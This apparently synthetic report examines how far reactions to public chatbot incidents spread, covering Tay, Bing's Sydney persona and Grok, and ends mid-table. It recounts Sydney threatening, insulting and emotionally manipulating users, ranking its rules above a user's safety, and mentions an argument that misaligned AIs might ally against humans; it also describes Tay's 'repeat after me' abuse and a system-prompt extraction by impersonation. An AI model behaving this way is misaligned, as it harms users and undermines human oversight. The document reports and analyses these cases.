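# How far reactions to AI chatbot misbehavior have spread, from Tay to Grok

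## What it means for a reaction to spread

When an AI chatbot misbehaves in public, people may act against that chatbot, the company behind it, or AI systems in general. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has provoked both narrow and broad reactions. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and the officials who responded acted against Grok, xAI and X. Around half a year later it produced sexualized images of real people without their consent, and the scandal contributed to a European Union ban that applies to every company offering an AI system in the EU.

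How often reactions spread like that, and why others do not, matters to an argument about AI risk. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. If humans would restrict all AI systems for the conduct of one, separate misaligned systems might share an interest in resisting humans even where their own aims conflict. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about AI systems of general ability, predicts such alliances because the systems would negotiate more easily with each other than with people. Shared punishment would be an additional motive.

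### Chatbots, models and shared flaws

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often learned automatically from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or content filters. A chatbot is therefore a system. One of the definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes ChatGPT as the model GPT-4o together with a chat interface, web access and other components. People use the word "chatbot" loosely, though. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, companions with a persona such as Replika, and even voice assistants such as Siri.

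The developer is the company that makes the model or the product around it. EU law calls whoever puts an AI system on the market a provider, and whoever uses it a deployer.

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer gives the model before a conversation. It can change a chatbot's behavior a great deal without any change to the model. xAI blamed the Hitler posts on old instructions that an update had brought back by mistake, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". If xAI's explanation is right, the fault lay in text that only xAI used, which gave others little reason to inspect a rival's chatbot. A fault that comes from training gives them more reason, because companies train their models in similar ways on similar material.

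Some evidence suggests that models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared their errors. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. The paper suggests three causes: the models all learn from large parts of the public internet, developers fine-tune them on human feedback in similar ways, and they all use the transformer architecture.

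The figure probably overstates the similarity because the paper measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Any two sensible forecasters will be too low on events that happen and too high on events that don't, so their errors will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a more robust result from earlier work, that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict for that pair. The paper concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. These measurements cover only mistaken answers, so they don't show whether a tendency to abuse or threaten users carries over from one company's model to another's.

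Chatbots from different companies can also share a flaw because they are built on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a "component sharing hypothesis", under which people wrongly rejected by one system are more likely to be rejected by all of them when many organizations adopt the same foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build) or models trained on the same data. By the same logic, misconduct in one product is evidence about every other product built on the same model.

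A reaction that spreads to other companies may be a reasonable response to a flaw their products share with the original chatbot, or it may be a judgment about "AI" that ignores the differences between products.

### Reach, force and causal link

Here, an incident is a publicly known episode in which an AI system said or did something that its developer disowned or the public condemned. Three scales describe each reaction: reach (how far it extends), force (how binding it is), and causal link (how well the evidence ties it to the incident).

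| Level | Reach | Force | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model itself | Criticism | Merely later in time |
| 2 | The developer's other products | Inquiry | Plausible |
| 3 | Named other developers | Voluntary change | Stated by those who reacted |
| 4 | All developers, through a general rule | Enforceable order or law | |

Some reactions to the July 2025 Grok episode did not spread far. A Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan, according to the Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025). Dawn describes a narrower order that blocked a series of Grok's messages. In both accounts, the order applied only to Grok. Poland's digital minister said his ministry would report Grok to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and seek a possible fine on X, so his reaction extended to another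 product in Musk's group.

An example of a reaction spreading to other named developers is from December 2026, when the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping apps that make non-consensual sexualized images from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). The example fits imperfectly because the question was more about the companies' role in distributing other people's apps than about their own chatbots.

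The ban has the longest reach. It is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the EU's AI Act. The recitals in the law's preamble that explain the ban do not single out any company. They say it covers systems intended to make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A general-purpose chatbot can fall into the second group even if nobody designed it to produce such material. The AI Act also applies to providers wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

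Reactions vary in force, and the weakest is criticism, which companies don't have to act on. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, called on Grok and other producers of language models to avoid antisemitic and extremist content. *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* (Andrews) describes an inquiry, the investigation of X that the Commission announced in late January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large online platforms assess and reduce the risks from their services. xAI made a voluntary change when it paused Grok's replies on the evening of July 8, 2025 and then removed the instructions it blamed. The Turkish order and the EU ban are enforceable. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up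 to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

The order of the middle two levels of force is debatable. An inquiry has legal power behind it, unlike a company's voluntary change to its product. The scale still ranks the voluntary change higher because an inquiry can close without changing anything.

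Reach and force vary separately. The Turkish order bound one chatbot, while the Anti-Defamation League's appeal was addressed to a whole industry and bound no one. A call for a general standard counts at the widest level of reach, and the force scale separates it from a law. A reaction is therefore broad only if it changes what other developers do or must do, not merely because it is addressed to them. It is narrow if it stops at the model or developer involved. The League's appeal would count as broad only if some other developer had acted on it, and the Commission's questions to Apple, Google and Meta would count only if those companies changed their practice.

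The causal link is strongest when the people who reacted gave the incident as their reason, as Poland's minister did when he announced that he would report Grok. The link between Grok's images and the EU ban is at least plausible. In mid-January 2026, in the middle of the controversy, the European Parliament announced that it would push for a ban, as Dell'Omodarme (2026) reported in *EU, apps that "strip" people are under scrutiny*. Andrews found that at a hearing later that month, members of the Parliament urged both action against Grok and a general ban. However, the ban's recitals give a wider reason, the spread of "nudification" apps in general. The resignation of X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, is an example of a reaction that was merely later in time. She resigned the day after the Hitler posts, but Dawn reported no known connection between the two.

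### Later rules and silent rivals

The date a law passed is poor evidence that an incident caused it, so each provision has to be considered separately. The Digital Omnibus became law after the scandal over Grok's images, but the Commission had proposed it before the scandal, on November 19, 2025, to simplify the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the law also postpones the duties on stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027. That delay had nothing to do with Grok. Only the ban on AI nudification apps may be an effect of the incident, and it was added to the bill late. The lead members of the Parliament left it out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*, and the Greens/EFA group says its own amendment added it.

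An inquiry can also be mistaken for a reaction to an incident that it predates. The European Commission was already investigating X when Grok made its Hitler posts in July 2025. That investigation began in December 2023, according to The Times of Israel's *EU says taking Musk's AI chatbot's antisemitism extremely seriously*.

A lack of public response can also mislead, because companies may react privately. Suppose a rival of xAI read about the Hitler posts, tried the same provocations on its own chatbot, and found and fixed a weakness within the week. That would be a broad reaction, but outsiders would probably never hear of it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) observes that companies have neither an incentive nor a duty to publish the problems they find while designing and testing their products.

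Newer laws add little to the public record. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but nobody has a mandate to publish those reports or collect them in one place. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only the gravest events at a handful of the most advanced developers, and they do not require public disclosure either. When other developers stay silent after an incident, they may have done nothing or a good deal, so although the public record can establish that a broad reaction happened, it can rarely rule one out.

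### What famous cases leave out

The core cases are the best-known chatbot incidents since 2016: Microsoft's Tay, the Sydney persona of Microsoft's Bing, Google's Gemini, and two involving Grok. They were chosen for their fame because a famous incident leaves enough reporting to show who reacted and against whom. Two other groups of cases are used to test any pattern these five suggest: chatbots that harmed vulnerable users, where the damage could build up over months of conversation, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that acted without permission.

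Even the large public AI incident databases are skewed toward famous cases. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers fill mostly from news stories, is not a representative sample, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The press prefers surprising or controversial stories, only a very small fraction of what it reports ends up in the database, and almost all of that is in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases over-represent large AI companies from the English-speaking world. They may therefore miss chatbot misbehavior in other languages, even when it lasts for weeks.

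The other large gap is slow harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces a single reportable event. Counts can also jump for reasons unrelated to the harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two cases for 2024 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the twelve matching entries for 2025 described individual people. Others were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. One company's decision to publish a number can apparently change the count by orders of magnitude.

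Choosing famous incidents also makes strong reactions look more common than they are, because the reaction is part of what makes an incident famous, and incidents that drew little reaction are left out. If no court, minister or newspaper had responded to Grok in July 2025, few people would remember what it wrote. But when rival companies fix their own systems privately, those broad reactions go uncounted, which makes reactions look narrower than they were. Nobody knows which error is larger, and a tally of famous cases cannot show how likely the next incident, famous or not, is to lead to restrictions on other companies' systems.

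## Microsoft's Tay, 2016

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter and the messaging app Kik on March 23, 2016. The company's research and Bing divisions built it to imitate a young American woman and to learn from the people who talked to it. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. Microsoft also ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and what the company did with XiaoIce that spring is the best evidence of how far the reaction to Tay spread.

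### How the posts came about

Tay posted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft stopped it. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported the next day that Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Tay also called for lynching and expressed support for Hitler.

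Users produced many of these posts by telling Tay to "repeat after me." Tay would then post whatever words came next, as Walker (2016) explained in the magazine *Reason*. Walker called this a poorly conceived piece of programming, but according to IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, it is still unclear whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay learned it.

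Parroting doesn't explain everything Tay said. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes a user who asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay answered that it "was made up". Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymized public data and on material by professional comedians. The answer could have come from that data or from what users had fed Tay during the day, and the exchange alone doesn't show which.

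The repeat function was a fault in Tay, but any company's chatbot that learned from strangers in public would be open to the same abuse.

Tay gave safe, canned answers on a few subjects, including Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage* therefore goes a little too far in attributing the failure to Tay having no filter. Microsoft had apparently prepared for certain arguments in the American news but not for people who wanted a chatbot to praise Nazis.

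### Blaming malicious users

Microsoft blamed users from the start. On March 24 a spokesperson attributed the posts to "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in a blog post titled "Learning from Tay's introduction". He wrote that the posts did not represent what Microsoft stood for or how it had designed Tay. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quoted him as saying Microsoft would bring Tay back only once it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

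In the post, Lee described a coordinated attack by a subset of people but also admitted a "critical oversight" by Microsoft. The attack got more attention than the admission. BBC's *Tay* took the apology to mean that Tay's views came from nurture, not nature.

An explanation like this limits how far a reaction spreads. If a group of hostile people on Twitter caused the problem, taking the chatbot off Twitter solves it, and there is no reason to suspect chatbots that those people never attacked, whether from Microsoft or a rival. Microsoft also had an interest in this explanation, because it was about to announce a major strategy built on chatbots, and a judgment that such systems were unsafe in general would have damaged it badly.

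The reasoning has a weak point, because people who had corrupted one chatbot for fun could do the same to the next one that learned from them. The attack was therefore also a warning to every developer with a similar design. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, drew roughly that conclusion six months later.

Some critics rejected the explanation but didn't extend the blame much beyond Microsoft. Walker faulted the company's programming. Brad Hayes, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that Tay wasn't getting the information Microsoft wanted and that the company had done nothing about it. He thought other companies should learn from the episode, but he didn't suggest that they stop, and he considered Facebook's planned chatbots a small risk. eWeek's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Debacle* treated the episode as a sign that AI in general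 was immature. This is spillover, the transfer of a judgment about one system to AI systems as a whole, but it didn't go beyond commentary.

### XiaoIce kept running

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 and later added a Japanese descendant, Rinna. Like Tay, both were chatty companions with a youthful persona, so if Microsoft had concluded that this kind of product was dangerous, it would have had reason to shut them down too.

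Microsoft kept its chatbots XiaoIce and Rinna online before it could fully explain why they had not failed as Tay had. On March 30, a week after Tay's launch, Nadella told Microsoft's annual developer conference that the company was "back to the drawing board" with Tay while it continued to develop the other two. According to the transcript, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (Nadella and Myerson, 2016), he also said that Microsoft wanted to learn why the social bots in China and Japan worked differently.

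In September, Nadella told the news site Quartz that Microsoft hadn't faced the same thing in China because the social conversation there was different. That explanation attributes the difference to the users rather than the software, which fits the account Lee gave in March.

XiaoIce's popularity was probably another reason Microsoft kept it running. It was talking to more than 40 million people in China, according to the technology site VentureBeat, and had been available for well over a year. Microsoft had far more to lose by closing it than by closing a one-day experiment. The decision to keep it shows that the reaction was narrow, but not why.

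In November 2016, Lui reported in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* that Microsoft had confirmed filtering "a range of topics" on XiaoIce, without naming them. The confirmation followed press reports that XiaoIce gave evasive replies about the Tiananmen Square massacre and a nickname for China's president, Xi Jinping. Chinese censorship explains such filters much better than Tay does. XiaoIce went offline on one Chinese platform in 2017, apparently because of political remarks it had made.

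### Zo, the cautious successor

Tay came back only once, on March 30, the day of Nadella's speech, when Microsoft put it online by mistake during testing. It posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one message several times a second to its more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again.

David Forstrom, Microsoft's director of conversational computing, called Tay a learning experience and told VentureBeat in October, "We won't back down". On December 5, 2016, Microsoft released a new English-language chatbot, Zo, on Kik, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft's new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn't always make sense* (2016). Kik was one of the two services that had carried Tay, so at least one outside company was willing to host Microsoft's next attempt within nine months.

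Zo avoided nearly everything that had gone wrong with Tay. It refused to discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter. When VentureBeat's reporter asked three questions about the alt-right, Nazis and the Third Reich, Zo objected each time and then ended the conversation with "Bye!" Zo wouldn't even say how many elected representatives Congress has, because its crude filter treated the question as political.

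Zo was also both too permissive and too restrictive. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, it told a reporter that the Quran was violent. A year later a critic found that it refused any mention of the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah while allowing talk of Christianity. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

Tay very likely shaped Zo's filters, but a Microsoft spokeswoman told Bloomberg only that the company was experimenting with a new chatbot through its "continued learning". VentureBeat also pointed out Zo's resemblance to XiaoIce, which was already avoiding political questions in China, so some of Zo's caution could have come from XiaoIce.

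### Regulators and rival companies

A search of press coverage from 2016 and of later accounts found no action by any regulator over Tay. Bloomberg and VentureBeat don't mention an inquiry in their December 2016 retellings of the story, nor does IT Pro in its later history of Microsoft's AI rules. The EU laws that officials later used or considered using against Grok did not yet exist.

The stakes also looked low. A March 27 article from the Future of Life Institute (2016), an AI think tank, discussed who is legally responsible when a system that learns does harm. It described the problem as less urgent for a social media chatbot than for an educational tool or an autonomous weapon. The author guessed that Microsoft was reprogramming Tay to be calmer. Developers took the matter even more lightly. When Nadella brought up Tay at the conference, the 5,000 people in the audience laughed, according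 to the US television station KSDK.

Bass (2016) reported in *Microsoft committed to talking products* that Nadella used the same speech to commit Microsoft to chatbots. One week after Tay, the company was asking other developers to make chatbots, and it presented the Bot Framework, a set of tools any developer could use to build one for Skype, Slack and other services.

Facebook is the best test of whether the reaction to Tay reached a rival. On April 12, less than three weeks after Microsoft withdrew Tay, Facebook opened Messenger, with its 900 million users, to chatbots from outside developers. In *Facebook Messenger's Product Chief Talks About His Love Of Chat Bots*, Kokalitcheva (2016) asked Stan Chudnovsky, Messenger's head of product, how many chatbots he expected within a year. He hoped for "thousands and thousands". Tay doesn't come up in the interview.

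Facebook promised to issue guidelines to developers and review each chatbot before allowing it on Messenger, Scientific American reported. The article discusses Tay at length but gives no sign that Facebook adopted the review because of it. Chudnovsky said work on the platform had begun about a year earlier, and a company that lets outsiders publish software to its users has reason to check that software anyway.

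Most of the planned Messenger chatbots also had little in common with Tay, since they delivered news and weather, took orders and sent receipts. Companies with such chatbots had less to learn from Tay than companies whose chatbots learned to talk from the public, so Facebook's calm may have been reasonable. The search for changes at rivals found material only about Facebook. It did not cover other laboratories' technical papers, where developers may have cited Tay as a reason for testing.

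### What Microsoft learned, and what others say it learned

The best evidence of a lasting effect is Nadella's interview with Quartz. He said one of his biggest lessons from Tay was the need to build AI "that is resilient to attacks". He compared the episode to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic until it fails. He described what he called a corpus attack, in which people pollute the text a system learns from and the system picks up the wrong things.

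Nadella also said Tay had made Microsoft think about quality assurance, including whether to launch a system on public data or try it on other data first and observe the results. He connected the experience to stronger "algorithmic accountability", meaning that a company answers for what its trained systems do. He described these as techniques Microsoft was still learning, rather than a rule it had adopted. A year later he said Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI.

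IT Pro tells a larger story, in which Tay was the wake-up call behind Microsoft's whole system of AI governance. Its account runs as follows:

- About three months after Tay, Nadella published an article in *Slate* on how humans and AI could work together under strict safeguards.
- In 2017 Microsoft set up the Aether Committee, an internal ethics board that could advise but not compel.
- In 2018 it created the Office of Responsible AI to write and enforce company-wide policies.

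The link to Tay is mostly IT Pro's own, though the dates fit. The article describes the policies as safeguards against a repeat of Tay, but Natasha Crampton, who led the office, never names Tay in the remarks it quotes. The uses her office singled out for review also had little in common with a rude chatbot. They included systems that could deny someone a loan, public-sector systems and anything likely to infringe human rights. Tay may have made executives more willing to listen, but Microsoft would have needed to address those concerns anyway.

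IT Pro also writes that Tay shattered any public trust in AI-based software. It offers no survey or other measurement to support this, and companies kept releasing chatbots throughout 2016.

Tay may have influenced the security guidance Microsoft published in 2019, which refers to protecting AI systems from "abuse, trolling, and extraction". Trolling is a fair description of what happened to Tay, and that same year a Microsoft security executive called learning from Tay really important for the team's knowledge. Whatever Microsoft learned did not prevent its second chatbot failure, Bing's Sydney persona, in 2023.

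### How the case scores

| Reaction | Reach | Force | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft withdraws Tay | The model itself | Voluntary change | Stated |
| Zo launches with strict topic filters | The developer's other products | Voluntary change | Plausible |
| Microsoft rethinks testing and resistance to attack | The developer's other products | Voluntary change | Stated |
| Microsoft creates its AI ethics board and responsible AI office | The developer's other products | Voluntary change | Plausible |
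| Facebook reviews Messenger chatbots before release | A named other developer | Voluntary change | Merely later in time |
| Commentators draw lessons for AI in general | All developers | Criticism | Stated |

The reaction to Tay was narrow. Its furthest well-documented effect was on Microsoft's own later products, and no court or regulator forced any of the changes. Only one change was at another company, and only its timing connects it to Tay. XiaoIce and Rinna, the systems most like Tay, don't appear in the table because Microsoft did nothing to them.

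## Bing's Sydney persona, 2023

Microsoft's next famous chatbot failure came seven years after Tay. On February 7, 2023, the company launched a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing (Microsoft, 2023). Unlike Tay, Bing's chat mode ran on a language model from another company, OpenAI. Within days, users were posting conversations in which Bing insulted them, threatened them or said it loved them. Microsoft restricted the chatbot ten days after launch, then relaxed the limits over the following months.

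OpenAI's role gave people a reason to look beyond Microsoft that they hadn't had with Tay, because OpenAI's own products might share the fault.

### A Microsoft chat mode on an OpenAI model

Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for Bing's chat mode, became public when users tricked the chatbot into printing its system prompt. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) reports in *Bing* that Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did this by posing as an OpenAI developer. The prompt told the model not to reveal the name Sydney and to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Several people got practically the same text by different methods, which makes it less likely that the model made it up.

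In February, Microsoft's *Experience Guide* (2023) described Bing's model only as a new OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customized for search. By April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) identified it as GPT-4. Bing sent the model each new message along with the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results. The model's earlier replies therefore helped shape the next one, which may be why conversations that had turned strange tended to get stranger.

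Willison suspected that the problem came from Microsoft's part of the product. ChatGPT had been public since November without outbursts like Bing's, and OpenAI had trained it on human feedback, a method in which people pick the better replies and the model learns from their choices. The leaked instructions made Willison wonder whether Microsoft had skipped that training and relied on instructions alone to control the model's behavior. This was only a theory, and Microsoft's April account doesn't settle it. Other companies using OpenAI's models had little to fear if he was right, but a good deal to check if the fault was in GPT-4.

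### Arguments, threats and a declaration of love

In one conversation, a user asked Bing where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022. The user pointed out that it was 2023. Bing suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, called the user "wrong, confused, and rude", and offered three ways to continue, one of which was to apologize.

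Von Hagen, who had published the instructions, asked Bing what it thought of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing looked him up online and called him a potential threat. It said its rules mattered more, but that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such exchanges, includes a harsher one in which Bing threatened to expose a user's personal information and ruin their chances of getting a job or a degree.

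Another user told Bing that it couldn't remember past conversations. Bing replied with a long lament about lost memories and asked why it had to be Bing Search.

In the best-known exchange, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose asked the chatbot about its inner desires. Bing said it loved him and insisted he was unhappily married. Bing also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* (2023).

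Microsoft could not blame all of this on malicious users, as it had largely done with Tay. Von Hagen and Roose were probing the chatbot, but the person who asked about *Avatar* was just trying to see the film. The threats also look more like misaligned behavior than Tay's slogans did, since Bing put its own rules above a user's safety. Willison warned against reading too much into such language, arguing that the model was predicting the next words of a conversation after training on too much bad science fiction. Bing also had no obvious way to carry out its threats, because the leaked instructions limited its actions to the chat box.

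### Turn limits and forbidden subjects

Microsoft first explained the behavior on February 15, in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The likely causes, according to Microsoft, were that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. The company thought most people would never encounter the problem. It told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, 2023).

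Two days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new conversation, so that earlier messages could no longer influence the model.

Within five days, Microsoft raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, explaining in *The new Bing and Edge* that many users wanted longer chats back. It said it had imposed the original cap because of "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not normally have found. Microsoft later raised the limits further, according to Digital Trends (2023), Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

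| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 (launch) | No limit | No limit |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| Within five days | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Between March 8 and June 1 | 15 | 150 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft also seems to have put some subjects off limits. A Bloomberg reporter found that Bing ended conversations that mentioned feelings or the name Sydney. Bing suggested the question "How do you feel about being a search engine?" but declined to continue when the reporter clicked on it. Microsoft did not confirm a ban on particular words and said only that it had updated the service several times.

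None of this slowed the product's expansion. Within weeks, Microsoft had added the chat mode to its mobile apps and Skype and announced that Bing was coming to the Windows 11 taskbar. In May, it dropped the waiting list. The April document describes the trouble as "conversational drift", in which long sessions led to replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or off in tone. This description understates the chatbot's threat to report someone to the authorities, but it is consistent with Microsoft's response. The company treated Sydney as a problem with long conversations and allowed longer ones again once it believed it could manage them.

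### OpenAI released the model anyway

OpenAI had more reason to react than any other outside company. On February 16, the day before the turn limits, it published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The title and date make it look like a reply to Sydney, and Prakash reported it in an article about Bing.

However, the statement is about ChatGPT and never mentions Bing, Microsoft or Sydney. OpenAI was responding to complaints since November that ChatGPT's outputs were politically biased or offensive. It promised to reduce bias, give clearer guidance to the people who rate the model's replies, and seek more public input. It also planned to let users customize ChatGPT, even to produce outputs OpenAI strongly disagreed with, whereas a company reacting to Sydney would more likely have promised tighter control.

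Around that time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AI tools in general "somewhat broken" and hinted at a need for regulation, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. He concluded that developers should show such tools to the world early, while there was still time to get them right.

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March, about a month after Bing's outbursts, so Sydney did not stop the release. It is harder to establish whether Sydney changed it. Microsoft and OpenAI had been testing GPT-4 together since late summer 2022, deliberately provoking harmful replies from the model without added safeguards, so much of the safety work predated Bing's launch. OpenAI could still have made late corrections after reading Bing's conversations.

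### Google capped conversations too

Google is the best candidate for a broad reaction. When it opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, it limited the number of exchanges in a conversation, as Microsoft had done with Bing less than five weeks earlier. Hsiao and Collins (2023), the two Google vice presidents who announced Bard, wrote in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that the cap was meant to keep conversations "helpful and on topic", and did not mention Bing.

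*Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), an MIT Technology Review article syndicated by SecurityInfoWatch, explained that language models are more likely to misbehave in long conversations and gave Bing's odd replies as an example. Google limited the length of Bard conversations but would not disclose the exact limit.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, knew about Sydney. In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a transcript from Hard Fork, the podcast Roose co-hosts, Pichai compared Roose's experience with a conversation he had once had with LaMDA, the model family behind Bard. LaMDA had played a lonely planet Pluto, and he had found the conversation unsettling. But when Roose asked about Bard's lukewarm reception, Pichai gave a different reason for Google's caution. He said this was the company's first release of this kind, and it wanted feedback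 and safety measures in place before it offered a stronger model.

Google had other reasons to be careful. In February, its market value had fallen by $100 billion after a factual error appeared in a promotional clip for Bard. The year before, its engineer Blake Lemoine had caused a public controversy by claiming LaMDA had feelings. Google's engineers may also have found the problem with long conversations in their own tests. The timing and the matching remedy make a link to Sydney plausible, but Google never confirmed one.

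Any caution Google learned from Sydney had to compete with commercial pressure. Pichai told Roose that he was asking teams to move urgently and that Bard would soon get a more capable model. When Roose asked whether OpenAI had been reckless to release ChatGPT when it did, Pichai said no.

About a year later, in The New York Times' *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose wrote that he had tried dozens of chatbots and none came close to being as edgy as Sydney. He found ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all bland. Chatbots might well have turned out this way if every developer had quietly trained its models to avoid another Sydney. But Sydney can't explain all of the blandness, because Willison had already contrasted ChatGPT's good behavior with Bing's in February 2023.

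### A senator's letter to five companies

The official reaction most clearly linked to Sydney is a letter from Michael Bennet, a Democratic US senator from Colorado. On March 21, Bennet (2023) wrote to the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Snap about the risks of chatbots to young people. Bing's declaration of love to Roose was only one of several examples he cited, including a case in which OpenAI's GPT-3 urged a research account to commit suicide. Nextgov's *'Alarming Content' from AI Chatbots Raises Child Safety Concerns, Senator Says* (2023) likewise traced the letter to a series of news reports about several chatbots.

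Bennet asked the companies to explain by April 28 how they assessed and audited their systems, according to The Star's *Chatbots' 'alarming' output prompts US senator to query tech giants on safety* (2023). A single senator cannot compel an answer, so the letter counts on the force scale as criticism rather than an inquiry. In an interview published on May 2, he told Axios that he had just received some replies and that they varied widely (*Sen. Michael Bennet on AI, TikTok and more*, 2023). At least one company said, in effect, that it was still thinking the matter through.

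The companies received the letter no earlier than the day Bard opened, so it cannot have caused Google's cap. It is still a case of spillover, because Bennet used the conduct of one company's chatbot as a reason to question other companies.

### The pause letter and the Italian order

Two much larger reactions to AI came at the end of March 2023. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling on AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Italy's data protection authority then ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. A timeline that began with Sydney would make both look like broad consequences of a chatbot that had frightened people in February.

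The signatories warned of profound risks from increasingly powerful AI and of a race between laboratories to build it. The Italian authority complained that OpenAI had suffered a data leak, had not shown a legal basis for training on people's personal information, and did not verify that users were old enough. These stated concerns were not specifically about Sydney.

The remedies also don't address Sydney's behavior. Bing already ran on GPT-4, so a pause on training stronger models would not have changed it. The Italian order restricted ChatGPT but not Bing, where Sydney had threatened people.

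The Italian authority was also interested in chatbots before the episode. It had restricted Replika, a companion chatbot from another company, on February 2, five days before Microsoft launched the new Bing. It is less clear whether Sydney prompted the pause letter. Some signatories may have seen Sydney as proof that companies could not control their models. But the letter used GPT-4 as its threshold and appeared within weeks of that model's release, so the release is a likelier trigger. When Roose described the letter to Pichai, he gave its warning about risks to society as the reason and didn't mention his own conversation with Bing.

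Pichai welcomed the spirit of the letter but did not commit Google to a pause. He saw no effective way to arrange one without involving governments, because a company that paused could not make its rivals do the same.

### How far the reaction to Sydney went

For scoring, Microsoft counts as the developer of the Bing chatbot and OpenAI as another developer, even though OpenAI made the underlying model.

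| Reaction | Reach | Force | Causal link |
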